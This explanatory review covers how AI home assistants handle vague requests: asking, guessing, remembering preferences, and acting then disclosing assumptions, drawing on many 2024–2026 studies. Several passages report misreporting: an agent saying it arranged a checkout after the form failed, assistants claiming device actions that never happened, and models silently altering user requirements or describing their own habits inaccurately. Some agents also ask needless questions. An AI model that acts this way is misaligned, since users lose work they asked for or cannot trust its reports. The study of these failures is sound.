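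Huang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B on IN3, a collection of vague and complete requests. The trained agent asked before answering 85.6% of the vague requests. An agent that questioned every user would score 100% on this measure, so they also checked how often the agent was right about whether to ask, across both kinds of request. The trained agent was right 84% of the time, compared with 66% for the untrained model. Other methods that asked about equally often on vague requests differed considerably in this accuracy, so how often an agent asks is a poor measure of whether it asks when it needs to.

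One of their examples shows how an agent can ask a good question and then misuse the answer. A simulated traveller who wanted to fly with a single airline asked for "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied this phrase into a malformed flight search, while the trained one found an itinerary that fitted.

Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question only where the test they use specifies one. Otherwise, they ignore the user's time, and the agent asks whenever it expects any improvement. A home assistant would need to require more than a minimal expected improvement before asking, depending on how much its users mind being interrupted. Human users might also answer less cooperatively than the language model that simulated them.

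The most recent evidence on large commercial models is less favourable to asking. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web browser tasks, such as comparing products, booking a stay or sending an email. A language model played 44 people, among them retired users and experts, and rewrote each task as that person might put it. The agent saw only the rewritten request and could ask up to five questions. On average, the agents met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the rewritten requests.

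Most of the models rarely asked questions when the task was to find information, even though the users' omissions were concentrated in those tasks. GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23% of these runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while the other seven each did so in less than 5%. Both asked much more often on tasks that changed something, such as placing an order, with GPT-6 Astra asking in 54% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49%. This fits Horvitz's rule, since a wrong order does more harm than a poor answer. However, GPT-6 Astra also asked in 21% of the information tasks when it had the complete original instructions, so it seems to have responded to something other than missing information.

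The questions were also often poor. Of the 609 that the nine models asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the repetition was reasonable. When users said they wanted to review an action first, the models asked in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm.

When a question concerned an omitted requirement, the agents then met that requirement in 14 of 20 cases on action tasks but only 10 of 33 on information tasks. The agents met 61% of those same information requirements when the original instructions stated them, so part of the shortfall is due to the difficulty of the tasks. The counts are small and pool all nine models, but they indicate how reliable a question may be in practice. The example above used the action-task rate of 70%. At the information-task rate of about 30%,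 asking about the brightness would have an expected loss of 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4, which is more than the loss of 2 from a wrong guess. At that rate, the assistant should never ask about brightness, and it should ask about the oven only when it is less than 28% sure.

In one task, asking made matters worse. An agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website held data for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original instructions, the agent asked nothing and succeeded. Guessing also failed in a travel task where the user had not given a year. Gemini 3.8 Flash booked for 2025, the passenger form failed, and the agent reported that it had arranged the checkout. In the first task, at least, the agent could have checked the website for the available year before asking.

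Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting in every run. The share of the simulated users' requirements that it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the 36 action tasks with complete instructions, success fell from 58% to 47%. Five tasks went from success to failure and one from failure to success. In the five new failures, the simulated user answered with a condition that was not in the instructions, such as a different year, and the agent followed it.

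These results are a weaker argument against asking than they look. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that the task did not contain, and 9% contradicted the task. A real person booking a trip knows which year they are travelling and would not have to invent it. But people also make up answers when asked about something they had not considered, such as the colour temperature of a lamp. An assistant that treats such an answer as a firm requirement may end up with a worse setting than its own first guess.

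Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect without relying on invented answers. When a model made a tool call with a value it had not been given, they withdrew the call and told the model not to use a tool in that turn. Models then asked or declined more often, but nearly all the model families completed fewer conversations correctly. The instruction sometimes came at the wrong turn, which may explain some of the drop. When the researchers intervened only at the right turn and replaced the model's call with a fixed reply, accuracy stayed the same or improved.

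Even perfect questions would have recovered only part of the score the agents lost in the browser tasks. Li and colleagues looked at the runs in which a model scored lower than it had with the original instructions. In 17% of those runs, the agent missed only requirements the user had never mentioned. In 60%, the agent used what the user said but still got something wrong.

### Early and late questions

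A question can also come too late to be of use. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a simple bound. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. If the agent cannot undo those actions, then

value of the answer at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

An agent that learns halfway through that it has been writing the wrong report can keep little of its work, but it has lost almost nothing if it just hasn't opened the data file yet.

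To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues used 84 task variants, each missing a piece of information. They inserted that information as a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally required, and did not let the agents ask for it. For comparison, they ran each task with complete instructions and, separately, with no clarification. They used four models from late 2025, one of which did only part of the tests. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

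The effect was clearest on MCP-Atlas, a set of short tool-calling tasks of 6 to 20 actions:

| When the information arrived | Missing goal: tasks solved | Missing input: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the actions | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

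A missing goal means the agent was not told what to produce, and a missing input means it was not told which data to use. Supplying the goal helped a great deal at the start and not at all by the 70% mark, while the benefit of supplying the input declined more gradually. Each figure for a late message comes from only 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for inputs, so differences of a few points mean little.

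The results of Gulati and colleagues do not support, as a general rule, their summary's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On MCP-Atlas, agents did clearly worse than with no clarification only when they received a missing input after 90% of the actions. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, late information still helped. Agents that learned the goal after 90% of the actions solved 71% of the tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. On the third test, a simulated office, agents failed most tasks even with complete instructions, so timing made little visible difference. However, the share of their earlier work that turned out to be unnecessary rose from zero when the clarification came at 10% of the actions to 22% when it came at 90%.

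In a separate set of 300 office sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three of the models decide whether and when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. That label is harsh, because every request in the study lacked something, although some of the gaps were harmless. GPT-5.2 did complete fewer sessions than Claude, 3% against 11%, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to its questions. The more useful finding is that both models tended to ask after much of the work was done.

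A command to a lamp is a single action, so the assistant either asks before it or not at all. With the dishwasher, the assistant has more time to ask. If the user makes the request at 19:30 and the assistant schedules the start for 21:00, nothing irreversible happens for ninety minutes. C stays at zero, and an answer about the tariff is as useful at 20:55 as at 19:31. But a question at 20:55 interrupts the film, so the assistant should ask at once, while the user is still talking to it. If the request was for every evening, the assistant could also run the machine tonight on its best guess and ask tomorrow, before the second run. On the California tariff in the earlier example, a wrong guess would by then have cost at most 12 cents.

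## The case for using what the assistant knows about this user

Tailoring means choosing a setting based on what the assistant knows about this user. An assistant without a memory can't do this, so it has to guess or ask every time. If it asks how bright the lights should be for tonight's film, it will ask again next week, and if it guesses wrong, it may repeat a mistake the user has already corrected. Supporters of tailoring think either guessing or asking can start a record of the user's preferences, and that it soon matters little which one the assistant used.

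The invented figures for brightness illustrate this, with 1 unit of inconvenience for a question and 2 for a wrong value. Suppose a typical film brightness suits 40% of users. Over ten film evenings, an assistant that always guesses causes 12 units of inconvenience on average, and one that always asks causes 10. Now suppose the assistant remembers the user's answer or correction, and the remembered value is right 90% of the time. The average total is then 2.8 units if it asks on the first evening and 3.0 if it guesses, so the choice hardly matters. A record helps less with the oven, because the assistant has to be 98% sure before guessing and the right time depends on what is in the dish tonight.

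The PEC-Home tests showed how much better a model handles very short requests when it can retrieve the household's past dialogues. *Personalized Home Assistant Using Large Language Model* (Cutbill, Monsler and Hayashi, 2024) had earlier proposed giving a language model such a memory. Its assistant decides when to take notes on the occupants' preferences, with their permission.

### Storing a condition instead of a device setting

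A note that the user likes the air conditioner at 20 °C for sleeping doesn't help much in a room that has only a fan. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* with IoTGPT, a prototype for Samsung's SmartThings platform. IoTGPT records the condition the user seems to want, such as a cool room, as well as the device setting that produced it.

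A language model reads the log of past commands and a list of how each command affects six properties of a home: temperature, brightness, humidity, noise, air quality and security. It then writes a table of preferred levels, such as "temperature: low". Each context, such as sleeping or exercising, has its own table, and a "normal" table covers everything else. The system can update the tables daily.

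When the user says "make the bedroom ready for sleep", IoTGPT works through these steps:

1. It splits the request into subtasks for the devices in the home, such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming the sleep light.
2. It writes the commands for each subtask but leaves a placeholder wherever the user gave no value, for example for the temperature.
3. It fills the placeholders from the table for sleeping. If the only cooling device is a fan, the model chooses a fan speed to suit "temperature: low", even if the user has never used the fan. It can also add a subtask, such as locking the windows for somebody who cares about security.
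4. It shows the user the whole proposal for review and stores any corrections for next time.

If IoTGPT has no evidence about the user, it uses cautious defaults and flags the uncertain choices. The user therefore checks one proposal, which takes less effort than answering a question about each setting.

The transfer from one device to another is still a guess. A fan moves air without lowering the room's temperature, so no fan speed is equivalent to 20 °C. Preferences can also conflict. For a user who likes a room both cool and quiet, the prototype turns on the air conditioner, because its list of effects omits the noise. The method works only for preference values, so it cannot supply the peak hours for the dishwasher.

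Yu and colleagues tested the transfer with 15 people aged 24 to 32. Each participant rated how three systems handled eight vague requests, such as "help me cool off", first in one simulated home and then in another that had some different devices. The other two systems were SAGE, which learns preferences for each device separately, and a rebuilt version of Sasha with the command log added to its prompt. All three ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table gives the average ratings out of 7.

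| Question | Home | Sasha | SAGE | IoTGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system include all the necessary commands? | First | 2.47 | 3.68 | 5.95 |
| | Changed | 1.93 | 3.90 | 5.78 |
| Did the devices suit the preferences? | First | 2.44 | 3.52 | 6.28 |
| | Changed | 1.93 | 3.72 | 5.63 |
| Did the settings suit the preferences? | First | 2.20 | 3.04 | 6.02 |
| | Changed | 1.93 | 3.18 | 5.57 |

IoTGPT's ratings for devices and settings fell somewhat in the changed home but stayed far above the others. Collecting a real history from each participant would have taken too long, so GPT-4o invented 100 log entries, and the researchers explained the resulting preference tables to the participants. One participant was impressed that IoTGPT "could still reflect my preferences even when the devices were different", but was referring to these invented preferences. The ratings are good evidence that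 IoTGPT can apply a given set of preferences to new devices, but no evidence that it can work out what a real person likes.

In a second study, the same 15 people set up three automation rules, including one to make the house "like a movie theater" whenever they watched television. They used the SmartThings app, SAGE, and two versions of IoTGPT, one with an empty task memory and one with a memory of 97 earlier tasks. Both versions of IoTGPT scored higher than the app and SAGE on a standard usability questionnaire. The memory of earlier tasks cut IoTGPT's response time by 69% to 76%. Both versions used the same preference tables, so this comparison measures the benefit of remembering how to do a task rather than what the user likes.

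Part of the appeal is that users may struggle to answer if asked about such settings. One participant said that even they "would have to think hard" about what a movie theater meant for them. Participants also had complaints. One found IoTGPT slow even with its memory, another worried that spoken commands might send private information to a company's servers, and a third objected that "the system suddenly raised the TV volume to 100". Yu and colleagues report the volume remark in discussing SAGE, but they suggest a built-in limit for IoTGPT too, because users currently have to catch such commands during the review.

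### Learning from ratings

Participants in the IoTGPT studies did not see the system learn from their own reactions. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a proactive assistant, one that offers help without being asked. It used people's reactions to learn when to speak up, how much to say and whether to ask before acting. The study therefore bears only indirectly on settings like brightness.

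The assistant used a small language model that the researchers first trained on simulated users. After an unwelcome suggestion, the system compares the model's internal activity on two texts: the response the user rejected, and the user's description of what they would have preferred. The difference between the averages of many such pairs gives a direction,

v = μ(preferred) − μ(rejected)

and the system adds a multiple of v to the model's internal activity whenever it writes a later response. Separate directions cover timing, autonomy, style and other matters. Each one gains strength when the user repeats a complaint and weakens when no recent feedback supports it.

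Thirty-four people each viewed ten storyboards, short illustrated scenes of the assistant acting during mornings, work, leisure and evenings. After each scene, they rated the assistant's timing, intrusiveness, usefulness, relevance to the situation and respect for their autonomy. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions. The adaptive version changed after every round of feedback, the static version never changed, and the mixed version used the feedback only in every other scene. The researchers told participants only that they were comparing "pre-configured assistant personalities".

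At the end, the adaptive version had higher average ratings than the static one for trust, comfort, satisfaction and how much the assistant had changed and adapted. The mixed version's ratings were generally in between. Xuan and colleagues treat these results as descriptive because only about 11 people used each version.

The static assistant was the most predictable of the three in the ordinary sense, and participants called it consistent, but several complained that their ratings seemed to have no effect. They appeared to want to predict how the assistant would respond to their feedback. People with the adaptive version noticed fewer interruptions during focused work and shorter messages after they had asked for brevity. Several people with the mixed version could tell which scenes reflected their feedback. Xuan and colleagues infer that adapting inconsistently may weaken trust even when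 each response is reasonable.

The study also shows that building a record can take a lot of the user's time. Giving five ratings after every action takes longer than answering one clarifying question. In ordinary use, the assistant would mostly have to learn from whether people accept, reject or ignore its suggestions. This system counts an ignored suggestion as a rejection, but its designers acknowledge that the user may have been distracted.

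### When an adjustment becomes a lesson

Learning from what people do anyway takes none of their time, but they may not realise they are teaching the system. The Nest thermostat, which went on sale in 2011, built a heating and cooling schedule from its owner's adjustments in about a week and then kept revising it. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed a Nest, and ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks.

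Most participants liked the Nest, but largely for its design and its phone controls. The learning surprised and frustrated them because it did not distinguish a routine from a temporary change. One man who was satisfied with his Nest in February 2012 was thinking of removing it by August. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat. The family turned the temperature down, and the Nest learned the change as a daily preference. He called it "too controlling". Yang and Newman suggest letting users flag an adjustment as an exception. Their participants were mostly men with technical jobs and an interest in new devices, so other owners might well have found the learning even harder to follow.

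Later researchers told people much more about what a heating control was learning. McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, installed a system called Squid in ten homes in early 2023. Squid controlled a radiator for households whose electricity price changes every half hour, and it learned how much warmth each household wanted at each price. It began with the formula

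target temperature = 22 °C − 0.245 × price in pence per kilowatt-hour

which gives about 19 °C at the study's average price of 12.5 pence. Whenever a user moved the temperature slider, Squid kept the chosen temperature for an hour, revised both numbers in the formula, and then went back to setting the temperature itself. It had a separate formula for each of five periods, such as mornings and weekends.

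The 18 participants had half an hour of training, and none formed a mistaken idea of what Squid learned. In the first three weeks, before the researchers began simulating cyberattacks, users made 31 adjustments on average. Yet several did not think of these adjustments as teaching Squid when they made them. One said, "I haven't really thought about that," and another said that in the moment "you don't register" that the change will also apply later.

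The button that confirmed an adjustment in Squid was labelled only "Save". In SmartThermo, the earlier heating control on which McAreavey and colleagues modelled Squid, the button was labelled "Save & Learn". They think in hindsight that this label might have reminded people, but they did not test it. SmartThermo's users give some reason for doubt. Three of the 20 said they had never thought about what the thermostat was learning. Several others believed that it learned their preferred temperature for each time of day, when it actually learned from the price. One of them mentioned pressing "save and learn" while explaining this mistaken belief. The label can tell people that an adjustment has a lasting effect, but not what that effect is.

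AdaHome avoids part of the problem because it learns only from plans that the user has confirmed or corrected. But a user who approves a plan for tonight may not want the same settings every time.

### Old, unusual and misattributed entries

Even when the user knows that the assistant is learning, the record of past choices can be a poor guide to what the user wants tonight, because people made some of those choices for reasons the system did not observe. During the daughter's visit, for example, the Nest could not detect that the lower temperature was for somebody else. Two people who share a home may also want different things, and a single record combines their choices.

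Squid's model of one participant was wrong in a subtler way. She had turned the heating down in the evening, when electricity happened to be cheap, and she suspected that this was why Squid's display put her outside the normal range. Under a formula based only on price, her choice would imply that she wants less heat when heat costs less. Others objected to Squid's estimate of the temperature they would choose if energy were free. One woman who always picked 19 °C asked where the estimate of 20-something came from. Nobody had ever faced a price of zero, so a figure that looked personal came partly from extrapolation and partly from the developers' initial default of 22 °C.

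The usual remedy for stale entries is to let them fade. In AdaHome, each past choice receives the weight

w = s³ × e^(−0.1 × t)

where s measures how similar the past request is to the present one, from weak matches up to 1, and t is the choice's age in days. A choice loses about half its weight in a week. To estimate the probability that the user wants a device on, AdaHome divides the total weight of the choices where it was on by the total weight of all the choices it retrieves, up to ten. In tests over several turns, this method matched the user's preferences 88% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a system that put past interactions into the prompt. AdaHome remembers only whether a device was on or off, so it could not learn a brightness of 20%.

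Lim and colleagues intended the method to withstand occasional deviations, but the formula does this only for frequent habits. Suppose a user has a lamp on for nine evenings in a row, then turns it off once because of a headache. If all the requests match equally well, AdaHome calculates an 85% probability that the user wants the lamp on the next evening. If the same ten choices come from weekly film nights, the probability is just under 50%, so the one exception outweighs the nine earlier choices. A longer habit would not change this, because each weekly choice has less than half the weight of the one after it.

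Fading also doesn't weaken an old preference if the user has made no newer choice. As time passes, every weight shrinks by the same factor, which cancels when AdaHome divides one total by the other. A user who returns after six months gets the same estimate as on the day they left. This matters little for a lamp, but for a factual value, such as the name of an electricity plan, the assistant should store the date with the value and later check that the value is still correct.

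A language model can also misuse an accurate record. Xuan and colleagues put the five most relevant recent interactions into their small model's prompt. In the kinds of situation the model had trained on, simulated users rated its results 0.08 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those it produced with no personal information. The researchers suspect that the model gave too much weight to recent cases. *Trust Your Memory* (2026) treats correct use of memory as a skill to test separately, because earlier home assistants used stored information only as background. A household record is therefore of little value until someone has checked that it improves the model's results.

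### Personal information and the feeling of control

Even with a perfect record, the assistant has to hold personal information and may reveal it. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this bothers people and whether giving them more say helps. The 450 participants, all in the United States, first supplied real personal details, including some they would not want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, then wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat about work or a family trip.

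The researchers varied the agent's access to personal details and its freedom to send messages, which gave nine groups of 50. The agent could use all the person's details, only those the person was willing to share, or none. It needed approval for every message, asked for approval only when a second model detected something sensitive, or sent everything itself while the person watched. The table shows the estimated differences on seven-point scales.

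| Change | Privacy concern | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent needs approval for every message; compared with using all details* | | | |
| Uses no details | −2.07 | +0.97 | +0.97 |
| Uses only shareable details | −1.39 | +0.88 | +1.10 |
| *Agent uses all details; compared with approval for every message* | | | |
| Asks only when it detects a risk | −0.79 | +0.49 | +0.67 (not significant) |
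| Never asks | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.14 (not significant) |

Together, the first two rows suggest that people objected to an agent revealing their secrets rather than to tailoring itself. People trusted an agent that used only shareable details nearly as much as one that knew nothing about them, and they were at least as willing to use it. Everyone whose agent used all their details saw it put at least one secret into a message. A remembered lamp setting would presumably cause much less concern, although a log of when somebody sleeps or leaves the house is sensitive too.

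Surprisingly, people whose agent asked only about risky messages felt more in control of their information than people who approved every message, by 0.48 on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). When the agent used all their details, their privacy concern also rose less and their trust fell less than in the other groups. Drawing on earlier research, Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approvals tire people and shift responsibility onto them.

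People who received only the risky messages also noticed leaks slightly more often (68%) than those who approved everything (62%), though with groups of this size the difference could easily be chance. Still, 62% is low for people who could read and edit every message before it went out, so routine approval seems to be a weak safeguard.

A home assistant would similarly set a remembered brightness without asking but request approval before unlocking a door. This depends on the assistant recognising which actions are risky. The detector in the experiment missed 61 sensitive messages out of 2,250, and people who experienced a miss reported trust 0.58 points lower. The researchers also replaced 11 participants whose agent had missed sensitive information without ever giving a correct warning. A real product could not replace such users, so its selective questions would probably reassure people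 somewhat less than the experiment suggests.

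## The case for acting and then saying what was assumed

Constantly asking users for approval tires them, and guessing silently leaves them unaware of what the assistant chose. The assistant can instead act on a reasonable value, tell the user what it was, and make it easy to change. Users then need to reply only if they want a different value, and they know what to correct.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

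The policy is older than language models. Spoken dialogue systems, such as automated telephone lines for travel bookings, often recognized callers' words incorrectly, so they had to confirm what was said. With explicit confirmation, the system asks a separate question, such as "Did you say Boston?", and waits for the answer. With implicit confirmation, it mentions the value while asking its next question, as in "Flying to Boston. What day?", and keeps Boston unless the caller objects.

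Implicit confirmation saves an exchange whenever the system hears correctly. If it mishears, the caller has to ignore the question about the day and correct the city, which is more awkward than answering "no". A common solution is for the system to ask an explicit question when it is unsure of a word and confirm implicitly when it has probably heard correctly.

In the film example, an explicit reply at 19:30 would be, "Shall I dim the living-room lights to 30% and start the dishwasher at 21:00, when I think your peak rate ends?" The lights stay as they are until the user answers. An implicit reply would be, "I've dimmed the living-room lights to 30%. The dishwasher will start at 21:00, because I'm assuming your peak rate ends then." The assistant has already dimmed the lights, but the user still has ninety minutes to change the dishwasher's start time. A mixed reply would be, "I've dimmed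 the living-room lights to 30%. Which electricity plan are you on?" This reply is closest to the flight example, because it confirms one value while asking for another.

However, the caller said a city and knows where they are going, so they will recognise a wrong one at once. The film watcher never mentioned a brightness or a peak hour. They can judge the brightness by looking, but if they don't know when their peak hours end, hearing "21:00" won't help them spot a mistake, and their silence is poor evidence that the value is right. They are more likely to spot one if the assistant names something they can check, such as the plan it assumed, which they can compare with a bill.

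### When a disclosure is worth making

Horvitz's rule weighs acting against asking, and a small extension covers disclosure. As before, p is the probability that the inferred value is right and L is the cost of a wrong one. Let d be the inconvenience of listening to the disclosure, q the chance that the user corrects a wrong value in time because of it, and r the cost of making that correction. Acting and then disclosing costs on average

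d + (1 − p) × (qr + (1 − q)L)

and is better than acting silently when

(1 − p) × q × (L − r) > d

In the earlier invented figures, a question caused 1 unit of inconvenience and a wrong oven time caused 50. Suppose that hearing "I've set it for 40 minutes" causes 0.2 units, that 70% of users would catch a wrong time, and that correcting it causes 1 unit. If a question always gets the right answer, the assistant should ask when it is less than about 95% sure, act and disclose between 95% and 99.4%, and act silently above that. Without disclosure, it had to be 98% sure before acting, so disclosure lets it act somewhat more often. If only 30% of users would catch the mistake, the 95% threshold rises to 97.7%, and disclosure helps very little.

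Saying a lamp's brightness percentage aloud has little value because the user can see the light. It is more useful for the assistant to mention what the user cannot see, such as the dishwasher's start time, the electricity tariff used to choose it, and whether the instruction applies only tonight or every night.

### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, adopts much of this middle view. Under the spec, a model that can't tell what the user wants should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. It should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions.

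A robust answer works under several readings of the request, and it is easier to give in words than with a device. An assistant that doesn't know which tablet a child uses can write instructions for several kinds. But it can set a lamp to only one brightness at a time, so in the home it usually has to make a safe guess.

For models that take actions, OpenAI adds a scope of autonomy, which is an understanding shared with the user of what the assistant may do, what it may spend, and when it must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks the assistant to plan a business trip to London and to "book everything" through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant lists its plan, including a preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, neither of which the user mentioned, and asks whether to go ahead. This is explicit confirmation, but the user answers one question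 about the whole plan instead of one about each booking.

Within the agreed scope, the assistant should choose actions that it can easily reverse. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it offers to archive them instead, so the user can recover any removed by mistake. Before an irreversible step, it might save a backup, and afterwards record what it did and how to undo it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date these rules for agents to September 2025, after the launch of ChatGPT Agent. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the company has since reorganised the document and, in October 2026, revised the guidance on side effects, so the examples above show the approach from a year earlier.

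Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so offering just one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want a different argument, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. By the same standard, an assistant asked to dim a lamp is too literal if it won't act until it hears a percentage, and too liberal if it also closes the curtains and silences everyone's phones.

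On long tasks, where waiting for an answer wastes time, the constitution suggests that Claude make its choices clear and reversible and keep working. It says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

Both companies want the model to proceed when a mistake would be minor and reversible, and to stop before serious or permanent harm. OpenAI relies more on an agreed scope, which the assistant must not exceed even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest, while Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement of what the person meant. The difference hardly matters for the lamp. For the dishwasher, OpenAI's approach makes it clearer that "when electricity is cheap" does not authorise a permanent rule, because every scope must have a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one.

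Some evaluators set a stricter standard. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, for example when the user has not said which patient, order or flight they mean. An agent fails if it silently picks one, or if it takes a consequential action and adds a warning afterwards, because it needed the user's answer before acting.

### What the models do

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its own document. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models actually behave by running 18 of them three times each on 86 everyday tasks, for a total of 4,644 runs. The tasks came from areas such as travel planning, personal finance and home energy. Each agent could search the web, run code, ask the user questions and submit an answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol played the user.

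Another language model then read each run without knowing which model had produced it. It found the first missing fact that could have changed the result and labeled how the agent responded. The table applies these labels to the dishwasher.

| Label | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Asks which electricity plan the household has, and schedules nothing until it knows |
| Proceeds and asks | Schedules the start for 21:00 and asks which plan the household has |
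| Proceeds with flagged assumptions | Schedules the start for 21:00 and says it assumed that peak hours end then |
| Proceeds with unflagged assumptions | Schedules the start for 21:00 and says that power is cheap from then on |
| Omits dependent content | Dims the lights and says nothing about the dishwasher |

A reply can state an assumption without saying that it is one. For example, "Power is cheap from 21:00" gives the user the value but presents a guess as a fact, so the user has no reason to check it.

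The GPT and Claude models, except for their smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions. The Qwen models and Google's models often filled in missing details without asking or telling the user. Song and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical travel plan that assumes the user has a car. A user who relies on public transport might book a room based on the plan and discover the assumption only later.

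The same families differed when a user's requirements could not all be met. GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative, again with exceptions among the smaller ones. Qwen models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. In a home, an assistant that did this would replace a value the user had stated without telling them. This is worse than filling in a missing value, because the user has good reason to think the assistant used the one they gave.

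When a questionnaire asked 14 models how they typically behave, 62.1% of their answers chose flagged assumptions. In practice, flagged assumptions made up 35.5% of the same models' responses to missing information. The distribution of answers overlapped with observed behaviour by 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by only 19% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 14% for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. A developer therefore can't find out whether a model discloses its assumptions by asking it.

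On a sample of 17 runs, the model that classified the runs agreed with the majority of three human readers 84% of the time when there was a majority, while pairs of those readers agreed with each other only 59% to 67% of the time. So broad differences between families are more reliable than small differences between models. The tasks also mostly ended in written advice, where a model can easily state an assumption. An assistant that speaks one short sentence after dimming a lamp may well disclose less.

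Developers may not be able to fix the habit with an instruction alone. Song and colleagues added one instruction at a time to the prompts of two Gemma models. One instruction told the models to leave out whatever depended on missing information, without asking or explaining. This behaviour rose from 1.6% to 11.6% in the larger model and stayed at 1.6% in the smaller one. Telling the models to ask questions both before and after answering worked far better, raising that behaviour from about 6% to 53% in the larger model and 62% in the smaller one.

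These results don't show whether a prompt can make a model flag its assumptions, because nobody gave the models that instruction. Leaving out part of an answer without explanation goes against what most training encourages, so a request for disclosure might work better. But the experiment suggests that developers should measure such a prompt's effect before relying on it.

Training a model on better examples didn't work either. Song and colleagues used two methods to train the smaller Gemma model on runs by Claude Opus 5. The Gemma model's overall behaviour became hardly any more like Claude's, and its handling of missing information became less like Claude's under both methods, though these changes could be due to chance.

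### Why the disclosure should come from the executed call

Even a model that always mentions its assumptions can describe them wrongly, because nothing forces its reply to match the call it made. In earlier examples, an assistant answered a failed brightness command as though it had worked, and Sasha falsely reported that every device was off. Reports in September 2026 described a similar fault in Gemini on watches, which said it had controlled devices when nothing had happened.

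A disclosure written by the model can share this fault. "I've set the lights to 30%" is useless if the call contained 30 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is about 12%, and harmful if it persuades the user not to check. Ordinary code in the application can produce a more reliable statement:

1. Before acting, it saves the device's present settings.
2. It runs the call and stores the arguments together with the result.
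3. It reads the device's settings again, to check that the lamp really is at 30%.
4. It compares each argument with the user's words and marks as inferred any value it can't find there.
5. It puts the important inferred values into a fixed sentence and offers to restore the saved settings.

The fourth step is crude. If the user said "half brightness", the code would not find "50" in the request and would mark a stated value as inferred. That mistake only makes the disclosure a little longer. The alternative is to have the model label each argument as stated or inferred when it writes the call. This handles "half" correctly but again relies on the model to report accurately what it inferred.

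The stored record of a call and its result works as a tool receipt. The software that runs the command writes the receipt, so it exists only if the command ran. The application can digitally sign each receipt to prevent a model from inventing one, and block any claim in the reply that has no matching receipt. The assistant then could not say it had turned off the oven unless a command to the oven had gone out and succeeded. But a receipt shows only what the device's software reported. If somebody has switched the lamp off at the wall, the command may appear to succeed while the room stays dark, which is why the third step matters.

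The call also leaves out some of what the user needs to know. Code can work out the dishwasher's start time from the delay in the command, but not the assumption about peak hours behind it. The model could state that assumption in its reply, but this is the most doubtful part of the disclosure, and the model is the least reliable source for it. In a better design, the model would call a tool with "cheapest time tonight", and ordinary code would look up the household's stored plan, calculate the delay, and report the plan, the hours and the date of the tariff.

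An agent that records an assumption may still not ask about it. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an agent that turns an engineer's written brief into settings for a program that designs the shape of a part. The agent tagged values it had assumed. When it could ask questions freely, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings of one type, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Limiting its questions to the tagged values removed those 45 but also lost three correct results, because the agent did not ask about some of the values it had tagged. One suggested remedy is for the software to keep a list of unanswered assumptions, so that questions about them no longer depend on the agent deciding to ask.

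### What undo can and cannot repair

The policy depends on the user being able to change the result, and undo is the simplest way to do that. If a lamp was at 80%, undo returns it to 80%, which is possible only if the application saved that figure first. Often the user wants an adjustment instead. Somebody who finds 30% too dark for a film probably wants 40% or 50% rather than the original 80%, so the assistant should accept "brighter" as well as "undo". If it dimmed the lights and scheduled the dishwasher together, it also has to work out which of them "undo that" refers to.

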